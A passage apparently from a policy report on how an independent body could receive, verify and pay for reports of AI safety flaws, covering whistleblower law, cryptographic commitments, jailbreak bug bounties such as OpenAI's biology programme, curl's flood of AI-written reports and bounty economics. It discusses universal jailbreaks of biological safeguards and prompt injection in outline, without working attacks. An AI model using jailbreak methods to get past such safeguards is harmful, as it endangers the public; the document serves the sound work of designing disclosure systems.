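Employees have usually signed a confidentiality agreement, and some face further pressure when they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws would have been little help, because most protect people who report a breach of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

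The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap in the United States. The bill offers no reward, but it would forbid companies to retaliate against staff who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the reporter would need only a reasonable belief and would have six years to bring a claim.

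The bill is not yet law. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the House version has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Its best chance may be the annual defence bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same text to that bill in June, and lawmakers were still circulating language for it at the end of November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

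Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among the plans of Scott Wiener, a newly elected representative who wrote several of California's AI laws. It also mentions a separate bill to support voluntary reporting of AI flaws.

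In the meantime, employees have to rely on state law. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for the federal bill, say California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only when the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Most findings that interest a review body would be that serious if true, but an employee with one suppressed test result may struggle to show it. Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York is an exception.

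The European Union is further ahead. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that the tool was launched at the end of November 2025 and is open to people including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. Early users reported at their own risk because legal protection against retaliation would start only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* explains. Since 2 August, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* calls the reversed burden of proof decisive, since a company that dismisses someone who has reported it must show that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report. Sayidali and colleagues complain that in the United States almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was connected to a report.

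The directive does not protect people who hack into a system for evidence, and its employment protections do not automatically cover researchers who have no contract with the company. Those researchers also can't use the whistleblower tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that people without a professional connection may use a separate complaints tool. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the tool also excludes complaints about the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. A third channel takes those complaints, but only from businesses that build on such a model.

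All three channels lead to a public authority. An employee who goes to a private review body may not have the same protection. The body should tell them this before it accepts any documents, and help them find a lawyer who can advise them on which official channel to use first.

### Two reports through the intake

In the shared jailbreak case, the outsider's first message is sent under the category "biological safeguards". In it, the outsider names the three models, says that nobody else knows, and includes a contact key and a fingerprint of the full report. Using a pseudonym does little harm to the outsider's credibility, because a specialist can test the method without knowing who found it. The outsider chooses the encrypted inbox, and the body names a specialist in model safeguards and asks for the method without any dangerous answers the models gave. None of the EU's channels would have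 worked for an outsider who wanted to stay unnamed.

The pseudonym does not fully protect the reporter, because a developer that receives the method can search its logs for the account that first used it. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a better way to identify the session in which a flaw appeared. The body should therefore get a safe harbour from all three companies before it passes anything on. If one refuses, protecting the reporter may mean leaving that company's model unrepaired. The body should decide in advance what it would do in that case and tell reporters before they hand over the method.

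The employee writes from a personal device on a home network and attaches no documents. In the message, the employee names the developer, gives "developer misconduct" as the category, lists people who must not hear of the report and mentions the release date if one is near. Before naming a specialist, the body checks for anyone who works at the company, has invested in it or has a close friend there.

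Full anonymity would make this employee's report much less credible, because outsiders can't reproduce a hidden test result and must rely heavily on whether the person was in a position to see it. A lawyer who knows the employee's name could confirm the employee's role to the body without revealing who they are. Because some companies mark each copy of a document to trace leaks, the specialist should write a fresh summary, and the employee should check it for anything that only a few colleagues could have known.

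Even if no money is involved, the receipt lets a dismissed employee prove that they raised the concern before the dismissal. But to use it, they would have to reveal that they made the report. An employer that never knew who made the report could also argue that the dismissal can't have been retaliation.

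## Checking a finding without spreading it

A timestamped receipt shows that a report existed on a certain date, but not that it is true or worth paying for. Somebody has to read the report to find that out. The reporter then has little left to bargain with, and one more person knows the dangerous details.

### Paying for something you can't inspect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the commercial side of this problem. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Arrow thought that buyers might instead go by the average value of similar information in the past. That would work badly for a review body. If one report in 200 is worth $1 million and the rest are worthless, the average is $5,000, so the body would greatly overpay for the worthless reports and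 underpay for the real one. People with real findings would then go elsewhere, which would lower the average.

Arrow added that the problem would disappear if sellers could keep property rights in the use of the information. A patent does roughly this for an invention, but patent offices publish the details. Arrow also pointed out that using information productively reveals some of it. For example, when a developer adds a filter to its model, attentive users may be able to work out what it blocks.

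The review body can avoid this problem by publishing a rule that specifies exactly what it will pay for and how it will test a claim. Reporters can then run the test themselves and learn whether their finding qualifies before they reveal it. Because the body decides what a finding is worth when it writes the rule, this works only for dangers that someone anticipated.

Another option is to use a trusted intermediary, who reads the report and tells the body offering the reward only whether the finding is real and how serious it is. The body promises the money based on that assessment and sees the details afterwards, if it needs them. This protects the reporter from the body, but both depend on the intermediary's judgement and discretion.

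A cryptographic commitment proves what the reporter knew, and when, without revealing it. The body then can't read a report, refuse to pay and later claim that its own staff had the idea first. But a commitment doesn't show how valuable the finding is, so the body still needs a published rule or an intermediary.

### What a commitment proves

The fingerprint in the intake procedure is a commitment. The reporter applies a hash function *H* to the report *m* and a long random number *r*, and sends the result, *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*). Suppose Ana sends her commitment on 3 March, and the body signs and dates it. On 20 March, Ben submits a full report on the same flaw. On 2 April, Ana hands over *m* and *r*. The specialist runs them through *H* and gets *c*, so Ana has priority by 17 days.

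Cryptographers call a commitment "binding" because Ana could not have changed her text after reading Ben's, and "hiding" because the body could not have learned about the flaw from *c* in March.

Commitments could also settle disputes over whether a developer already knew about a flaw when it rejected a report. Each month, the developer could deposit commitments to the flaws on its internal list. To reject a report as a duplicate, it would have to open the matching commitment for the intermediary. These disputes will probably become more common, because AI tools lead different people to the same flaws. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that the same flaw can now be reported several days in a row, and that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network software HAProxy, has seen this happen.

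The commitment doesn't show that Ana's claim is true, or that she didn't copy it from Ben's notes. It also rewards vague writing, because a text containing only "this model will help with dangerous biology if you ask it cleverly" would match almost any later jailbreak. The body should therefore credit Ana only for what a specialist could have reproduced from her text alone.

### Proving a flaw without showing it

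A reporter could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a flaw exists while keeping it secret. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that, for computations, the proof shows that somebody ran a particular program on a particular input and got a particular output. For a software flaw, the input is the attack, which stays hidden, and the output shows that the program did something it should never do. The proof is short, and the recipient can check it in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours.

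Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, produced such proofs for real software to spare security analysts the choice between telling the public and telling only the vendor. Their examples were Heartbleed, which leaked information from the encryption software OpenSSL, and a memory flaw in the media software FFmpeg. Both flaws were already well known and affected old versions, so the work demonstrated the method without disclosing new flaws.

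*Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) proposes using the same idea in bug bounties for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The proof reveals the state of the ledger before and after an attack but hides the transactions in between. Because the proof system follows the same rules as the live blockchain, a valid proof means the attack would work there too. This method suits blockchains well because people can recognize the harm, such as an emptied account, without an expert's help.

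Most AI findings are much harder to express as zero-knowledge proofs. A proof needs an exact condition that a program can check, but experts have to judge whether an answer would give real help to someone building a weapon. A second program could grade the answers, but a reporter might then find nonsense that satisfies it. An outsider also can't run a closed model on their own computer, so the developer would have to produce the proof and would see the prompt. The employee's evidence of a hidden test result may involve no computation that anyone could prove. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as one that would let a thief copy the model.

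### Three standards of proof

Somebody therefore has to see most findings, and the body must decide what would convince it.

| | What it can establish | Who sees the details | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | That the reporter did a specified thing | Whoever runs the test | Misses dangers that the test leaves out |
| Panel's judgement | How much the finding matters | Every panel member who reads it | Experts disagree, and their standards change |
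| Reproduction by an independent evaluator | That the claimed behaviour really happens | The evaluator's team | Doesn't settle whether the behaviour matters |

The records of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, show the difference between reproducing a finding and judging it. In November 2026 its maintainers received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from an automated Anthropic service. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the findings came with "reproducers", which are files or commands that trigger the problem. The maintainers confirmed only 5 as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was so wrong that its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports described something real, but most of them had little to do with security. Stenberg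 adds that the team had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. A panel's verdict therefore depends partly on when it reviews a finding, and some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier.

An independent evaluator with good access can work quickly. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early versions of an OpenAI model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, the model refused only about 2 per cent of the hazardous requests in one test, although earlier models had refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and SecureBio sent its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.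 SecureBio could test the fix on the model itself, which a panel reading a written report can't do.

To check the shared jailbreak, an evaluator must run the method on all three models and a panel must judge whether the answers are dangerous. The employee's report is harder to check. An evaluator with access to the same version of the model could repeat the hidden test, but the accused developer would have to grant that access. Without it, a panel must judge the documents and the employee's position in the company.

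Nobody should reproduce a hazard that has no fix, because that could mean carrying out part of the attack. A panel can start with the outline and give each expert only the part they need to assess. If one expert thinks an essential step is impossible, the others may never have to see the rest.

### OpenAI's biology bounty as a fixed test

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered the version of the chatbot that carries out tasks for the user. Applications opened in July 2025 for a ten-level challenge on biological and chemical dangers. A round for GPT-5 followed, with testing from 16 September. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in security, chemical or biological risk, or red teaming (attacking a system to test it). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the main prize was for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten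 questions, with a smaller prize for the first team to do so with several prompts.

The GPT-5.5 round opened for applications on 23 April 2026. OpenAI reduced the questions to five and limited testing to the model in the desktop version of Codex, its programming tool. It drew participants from its list of trusted testers and from new applicants it had vetted. A winning prompt had to get answers to all five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, the system that checks for forbidden content. Only the first prompt to do this would earn the full prize.

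When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July, it doubled the top reward and kept the vetting and the non-disclosure agreement. People can now apply at any time, and those who applied for the GPT-5.5 round don't have to reapply. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know which newer models the programme covers.

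The test is well designed in several respects. Requiring a single prompt to work on every question separates a general method from a trick that works on one topic. Starting from a clean chat rules out methods that wear down the model's refusals over a long conversation, and it lets OpenAI repeat the attempt exactly. Before submitting anything, participants can also see whether the model answered, which deals with much of Arrow's problem. But they are working inside OpenAI's product, so the company may be able to find the method in its logs before anyone reports it. A commitment the participant had already lodged with an outside body would help in a dispute.

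The five questions still have to represent a whole field, and a method could fail on one of them but be extremely dangerous elsewhere in that field. Someone who needs five different prompts may be as dangerous as someone who needs one, but the GPT-5.5 terms dropped the separate prize for using several prompts. OpenAI may pay for "partial wins" at its discretion, so its staff still have to judge difficult cases. For the shared jailbreak, a review body could write one set of questions for all three models, so the reporter wouldn't have to qualify for three separate programmes.

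### Failures that happen only sometimes

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that company programmes are too narrow and too secretive. It objects to the GPT-5.5 round's vetting, non-disclosure agreement, restriction to a single product and short duration. The July changes addressed only the duration. The author suggests a practice environment where applicants could show how they work, so that talented people without a track record could get in.

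The author also criticises OpenAI's public safety bounty, which had made only six awards. Recent awards averaged $250, the minimum. The post says the programme began in July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six awards may cover a few months rather than most of a year. The author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but too few people might know about the programme, or the company might be avoiding payouts. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it has accepted or rejected. The author suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons but without exploitable details. A review body could do the same.

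The post's most interesting objection is to OpenAI's reproducibility rule, which requires certain attacks to work at least 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI's announcement applies this threshold to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that takes control of somebody else's AI agent, but the post treats it as a general threshold. The programme's rules, as the post quotes them, allow less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The author still thinks the burden is far too heavy, because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once.

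Arithmetic supports the author's argument. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A threshold of 50 per cent would exclude this attack, although a patient person with an ordinary account could use it in an afternoon.

One objection is that engineers can't fix what they can't reproduce. According to Pogorelec's account of OpenAI's security bounty, a reliable demonstration helps them isolate the bug, see when someone can exploit it and understand its impact. It also lets them check the repair. If a failure occurs 1 per cent of the time and they test 20 times after an ineffective fix, they have an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

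This reply is right about an event that nobody can repeat, but a low success rate can be tested by repetition. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, about 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. After a repair, 300 attempts without a success are good evidence that the rate has fallen below 1 per cent. A review body could therefore ask reporters for the number of attempts and successes, then repeat the test on the same scale. It could base its threshold on how many times a determined attacker would succeed before the developer noticed. For biological findings, a program should count the successes and delete the answers, or the check would accumulate dangerous material.

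Some reports will describe an event that never happens again. The body can keep these on file without paying for them, in case a later report describes the same thing.

### Five real reports in a thousand

When real findings are rare, even a good screen passes mostly false reports. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 reports are real, and the first screen catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly passes 2 per cent of the other 995. On average, it sends on 4.5 real reports and 19.9 false ones, so only about 18 per cent of the roughly 24 reports it passes are real. The screen is rarely wrong, but it starts with 199 false reports for every real one.

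A second screen of the same quality would raise the proportion to about 91 per cent. It would also miss some real reports that the first had caught, so the body would lose 19 per cent of all real reports instead of 10. These figures assume that the two screens make independent mistakes. If the second assessor just reads the first assessor's notes, the improvement will be much smaller.

AI makes false reports both more numerous and more convincing:

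| | Reports passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reports, 2% of false ones pass | 24 | 18% |
| 2,000 reports, 2% of false ones pass | 44 | 10% |
| 1,000 reports, 6% of false ones pass | 64 | 7% |
| 2,000 reports, 6% of false ones pass | 124 | 4% |

Every row has 5 real reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each report to curl takes hours to days of work, with better reports taking longer. If each report took one working day, the specialists' workload would rise from about five weeks to nearly six months.

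### What happened at curl

curl began paying for vulnerabilities in April 2019, through HackerOne. Stenberg gives the history in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure* (2026). The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. For years, over 15 per cent of reports were real, but in 2025 the figure fell below 5 per cent as people submitted plausible nonsense that AI had written. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) reports that in January seven arrived within sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, but none was a vulnerability. The project stopped paying at the end of the month.

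The curl team also moved its reports to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but soon regretted it because GitHub emailed the full text of each report and the team could not turn this off. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering a bounty.

Most of the nonsense reports then stopped, but the workload remained. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the confirmed rate was back to 15 or 16 per cent and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with help from AI. By May there was more than one a day. The end of the bounty was probably not the main reason for the better quality, since maintainers of many other projects saw the same change and Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the main cause was better tools. The experience does show that removing the money does not guarantee a manageable workload.

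People had suggested that curl charge for each report. Suppose the prize is $10,000 and a careless reporter thinks a machine-written report has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning. Submitting it is worth $50 to them on average, so a deposit of slightly more than $50, lost if the report fails, should deter them. Someone with a 20 per cent chance would still expect to gain about $1,960. Stenberg rejected an entry fee, at least for now, because international payments and refunds are a nuisance and some people with real findings would stay away. If a review body took deposits, the payment records could also identify pseudonymous reporters. A known researcher could vouch for the reporter instead, which would avoid a payment record, but the researcher would then know who had reported something.

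A reputation system is free for the reporter. Stenberg found HackerOne's existing reputation system insufficient and wanted to be able to ban abusive users, limit how often people could report, and set a minimum account age. These rules suit people who report many small flaws, but someone with a catastrophic finding may report only once, from a new account. A good record could get a report read sooner, but reporters without one should still be able to submit.

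Many programmes now ask for, or reward, a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. Clubic reports that OpenAI's security bounty adds 15 per cent for a reproducible one, although the company doesn't present this as a response to machine-written reports. Requiring a demonstration is sensible for a jailbreak. But AI can write demonstrations too, as the 45 reports to curl showed, and requiring one for a hazard without a fix would mean asking the reporter to do something dangerous. In its own policy, curl asks for something more modest, a brief explanation of the problem in the reporter's own words.

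curl's most recent step was to give up secrecy for minor flaws. From 26 October 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help to assess them. Only high and critical ones stay private, and over 90 per cent of recent submissions had fallen below that level. A review body could likewise send ordinary flaws straight to the developer and keep its specialists for reports that need secrecy. But curl can let reporters do the first sorting because, in Stenberg's experience, they almost never understate a problem. Someone who stumbles on a biological hazard might not realise how serious it is, so the body would have to sort these reports itself before anyone else saw them.

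## How large the bounty should be

The curl bug bounty paid an average of just over $1,100 per confirmed vulnerability. A search for a catastrophic flaw can take months and usually fails, so a review body would have to offer far more. The bounty should be large enough to make the search worth a skilled person's time, but a very large one could exhaust the body's budget, give its assessors more reports than they can review, and encourage dangerous searches.

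### What a search costs the searcher

Suppose a researcher needs 200 hours to look for a universal jailbreak and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. The search costs them $20,000. If they have a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize must be $200,000 for them to break even on average. With a prize of $50,000, they would need a 40 per cent chance.

Some programmes pay only the first person to succeed, so a researcher's odds depend on who else is searching. If 20 equally good researchers each spend 200 hours and one of them is certain to win, each has a 5 per cent chance, and the prize has to be $400,000 for them to earn an average of $100 an hour. A large prize also draws in more researchers, which lowers everyone's odds and offsets part of the added incentive.

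The calculation also assumes people don't mind risk. Someone with rent to pay may refuse a nine-in-ten chance of earning nothing, even if the prize is fair. The body could share the risk by paying some of the researcher's costs in advance. A grant of $10,000 would cut the prize the researcher needs from $200,000 to $100,000 without changing the body's average cost. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), an economic study of bounties on HackerOne, describes a similar arrangement at Google, which pays established researchers a retainer and adds bonuses for results.

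Most bounties are much smaller than these figures. The median on HackerOne was $800, or eight hours' work at $100 an hour. Most of the researchers there work part time, more than a quarter are full-time students, and many want experience or a reputation as much as money. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of how software companies set bounties, recognition worth an extra dollar to the researcher reduces the best cash bounty for a severe flaw by 50 cents.

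A review body can offer less recognition than a software company, because the winner may never be able to tell anyone what they found. It would probably have to make up some of the difference in cash.

### The value of a finding, and the limits on the price

A finding is worth at most the harm it averts. Suppose a flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone kills a million people, or 100 deaths on average. If each life is worth $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion, and a report with a 60 per cent chance of leading to a fix in time is worth $600 million. No review body is likely to offer that much, so the value of a finding rarely limits the bounty.

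If a jailbreak reveals only what weaker models would also provide, as largely happened with Fable 5, the danger is small and fixing the jailbreak may avert almost no harm.

The choice of a bounty *B* can be written as a problem of maximising

*N*(*B*) × (*V* − *B*) − *A*(*B*) − *S*(*B*),

while keeping *N*(*B*) × *B* + *A*(*B*) within the annual budget.

*N*(*B*) is the number of real findings people report in a year when the bounty is *B*, and *V* is the average value of the harm each finding averts. The body subtracts *B* from *V* because money paid to a reporter can't fund other safety work.

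*A*(*B*) is the cost of assessing every report, including the false ones. It depends on who may submit reports as well as on the size of the bounty. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, but roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

*S*(*B*) is the harm that the search itself causes through leaks, accidents and new dangerous ideas.

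Leaving out *A* and *S* for a moment, the best price depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*, the percentage by which real findings increase when the bounty rises by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rise brings in *e* per cent more findings, each with a net value of *V* − *B*. It also adds 1 per cent of *B* to the cost of every finding that the body would have received anyway. At the best price these two effects balance:

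*e* × (*V* − *B*) = *B*, so *B* = *V* × *e* / (1 + *e*).

The best bounty is a sixth of the value of the finding if the elasticity is 0.2, or $100 million in the example, and half the value if the elasticity is 1. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* concludes that for minor flaws the vendor should likewise offer half of the cost it expects if a user discovers the flaw.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that Google paid bounty hunters a total of $17 million in 2025. A single $100 million award would equal nearly six years of payments at that rate. In practice, the body's budget would limit the award long before the value of the finding did, and the body should ask how many more findings it would get by paying more.

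### What a higher price buys

Sridhar and Ng were the first to estimate this elasticity in an academic study. They used records from August 2014 to January 2020 of HackerOne programmes with over 50,000 valid reports in total. For a typical programme the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the bounty would increase the number of valid reports by about 7 to 15 per cent. In their main model, a programme that receives four valid reports a month would get roughly one more every two months if it doubled its bounty.

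The true figure may be higher. The study could not control for severity, and severe bugs pay more and take longer to find. A company might also raise its bounty because it was getting fewer reports, which would make money look less effective than it is. The study corrects statistically for this reverse causation in some other variables but not in the bounty. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies with small budgets believe they can run a useful programme.

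Google's data support the low figure for bugs in general but not for the best ones. Wang and colleagues divided the percentage change in bugs by the percentage change in the average reward that Google paid:

| Type of bug | Elasticity | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
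| Bugs in the most sensitive systems | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The last figure is large but comes from very few bugs. The paper's numbers imply about 6 in the 18 months before the rise and about 20 in the six months after it. The top reward for these systems also went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive ones stayed the same, so some of the increase came from people shifting their search between systems. The number of bugs that Google's reviewers rated as severe rose little more than the number of bugs overall.

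Wang and colleagues suggest two types of researcher. Incidental researchers find a bug while using a product, and once the reward makes reporting it worth the effort, a larger one hardly affects them. Professional researchers earn much of their income from bounties and choose targets partly by how much they pay. Someone who hunts for universal jailbreaks probably resembles the professional, which is a reason to expect an elasticity above 0.2. Someone who stumbles on a new biological hazard is closer to the incidental type, so a very large reward would do little to encourage them to report it.

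Neither study provides much evidence about rare experts. Both mostly cover people skilled at finding software bugs, and a virologist with a secure job may not respond to prices in the same way. If a programme admits only vetted people, a larger prize also can't bring in anyone the vetting keeps out. Google's average payment for an exceptional report rose from about $5,000 to $13,000, so applying Google's elasticity to prizes of $200,000 is largely guesswork.

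The uncertainty matters because a higher bounty goes to everyone who qualifies, including people who would have accepted less. Suppose a body offers $100,000 and receives 800 reports a year, of which 4 are real. Assessing a report costs $500 on average. The body doubles the bounty, and the total number of reports doubles too:

| Elasticity of real findings | Real findings a year | Extra prize money | Extra assessment | Cost of each extra finding |
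|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6 | $519,000 | $400,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1.34 | 10.1 | $1.6 million | $400,000 | $330,000 |

With the low elasticity, each extra finding costs almost eight times the advertised prize, so the body might do better to spend the $1.5 million on a permanent team of testers. With the high elasticity, the larger bounty is probably worth the money.

A low elasticity also makes it expensive to compensate for a tiresome application process with a larger bounty. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) uses Sridhar and Ng's estimate to argue that companies can't offset strict anti-spam rules by raising prices. If vetting and paperwork put off a fifth of the people with real findings, a body facing an elasticity of 0.2 would have to roughly triple its bounty to get them back (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), so simplifying the form would be cheaper.

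A review body can also increase the supply of findings without raising the bounty. In a survey that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter of HackerOne's top researchers had held back a vulnerability for fear of legal trouble because the affected company had no disclosure policy. A safe harbour could matter more to these researchers than a larger bounty. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard on the market for flaws that vendors don't yet know about. It concludes that defenders can reduce attackers' stockpiles more efficiently by rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws. A review body could similarly pay for a tool that tests every new model for a known type of weakness, although the tool itself would need careful handling.

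### Rules for setting a price

Most software companies set bounties by severity tier. Google publishes a maximum reward for each type of bug and each group of systems, and its reviewers adjust the payment for how easy the bug is to exploit and how good the report is. Tiers let researchers estimate what they might earn before they start. Without an agreed severity scale for jailbreaks, however, two panels could put the same jailbreak in different tiers.

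A review body could avoid some of these arguments by basing its tiers on test results rather than predicted deaths. For example, it could pay $200,000 for a method that gets one model to answer the whole set of questions, plus $50,000 for each additional developer whose safeguards the method defeats. For the shared jailbreak, the smaller payments would give the reporter a financial reason to check the other models, whereas paying the full price three times would overpay for what may be a few hours of extra work.

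Some cryptocurrency projects instead pay a share of the value at risk. If a flaw would let a thief take $50 million and the project pays 10 per cent, the reporter gets $5 million. The public ledger shows how much money the flaw exposes, and the project can pay from the funds the report saved. But in a pandemic, nobody can look up the expected number of deaths, and preventing them doesn't produce money to pay the reporter.

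The forum proposal uses a version of the same idea, offering $100 million for a risk with annual odds above 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths a year, so the bounty is 25 cents per expected death. At that rate, the bounty for the flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people would be $25. Paying in strict proportion would therefore exhaust the fund on the largest risks and pay less than the cost of an hour's work for smaller ones. A body that pays for specific flaws should set its bounties by starting with the cost of finding them.

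The bounty could also rise until somebody claims it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes an auction in which the reward starts low and grows by a fixed amount each period, and only the first reporter gets paid. The organiser doesn't have to guess the right price, and the rising reward allows for flaws becoming harder to find. Sridhar and Ng found that older programmes received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than younger ones.

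But a rising reward gives people a reason to wait. Suppose the reward stands at $200,000 and grows by $10,000 a month. If a finder thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a rival will report the flaw in the next month, waiting gains them about $10,000 against an expected loss of $6,000. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20,000, and they would do better to report at once. People with rare skills and few rivals are the most likely to wait, and each month they wait leaves the public exposed to a catastrophic flaw.

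In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, by contrast, the best bounty for severe flaws falls as testing makes it less likely that any remain. The two approaches differ because one accounts for the extra work of finding scarcer flaws and the other for the lower chance that a search will find any. A body could raise the bounty while it has good reason to think that serious flaws remain, and stop when the next increase would cost more than its expected benefit.

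Another option is to match the prices paid by exploit brokers, companies that buy working attacks and resell them. Wang and colleagues say brokers tend to offer sums orders of magnitude above company bounties, though for a much narrower range of bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites research by Allodi that found underground prices comparable to or higher than legitimate ones. The possibility of misuse may also affect how many flaws are reported. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes run by financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month, perhaps because some hackers sold those flaws elsewhere. Better security at banks could also explain the difference, and Sridhar and Ng can't distinguish the two explanations.

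*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company deciding whether to offer a bounty when the hackers it attracts might exploit what they find. A review body also faces the problem that a seller can copy a jailbreak and sell it twice, so matching a broker's price would not get it a broker's exclusivity. A promise to match any offer would also reward people for threatening to sell elsewhere. Many researchers will accept less from a buyer who intends to fix the flaw. The body should treat broker prices, where it can learn them, as a warning that its own bounty may be too low, and should refuse to bargain with anyone who mentions a rival bid.

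Bounty tiers based on test results seem the best starting point for a review body. It can revisit the amounts each year, considering how many findings it received and how long researchers say they spent on them.

### What AI developers offer

The rewards that leading AI developers have advertised are mostly well below $200,000:

| Programme | Date of figure | Top reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
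| OpenAI, security | November 2026 | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical vulnerability |
| OpenAI, biology | July 2026 | Twice the top prize in the GPT-5.5 round | A universal jailbreak of biological safeguards |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | $7,500 | A severe, consistently reproducible flaw, with suggested remedies |
| Anthropic, model safety | 2025 | $25,000 | A universal jailbreak |
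| Anthropic, model safety | August 2024 | $15,000 | A universal jailbreak in a high-risk field |
| Google, main programme | July 2024 | $101,010 | A bug in the most sensitive systems |

Anthropic's 2024 figure is not its current offer but shows how its offers have changed. Google's main programme covers ordinary software as well as AI products. SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI decides safety awards at its own discretion. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the safety programme doesn't accept issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

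If a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of winning the top reward and values their time at $100 an hour, OpenAI's top safety reward of $7,500 pays for seven and a half hours of work. Anthropic's $25,000 pays for 25 hours, and OpenAI's top security reward of $172,000 pays for 172. These programmes may still attract people who work quickly, expect good odds or enjoy the work. But OpenAI's top security reward is about 23 times its top safety reward, so researchers who care about money have a strong reason to look for ways into its computers rather than for unsafe behaviour in its products.

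OpenAI's security rewards have grown quickly. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the maximum would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI changed the scheme again on 2 November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the middle of the range that OpenAI pays for a medium, high or critical flaw is now, on average, over four times as high as before. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or the platform for outside developers can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional critical findings stayed at $100,000.

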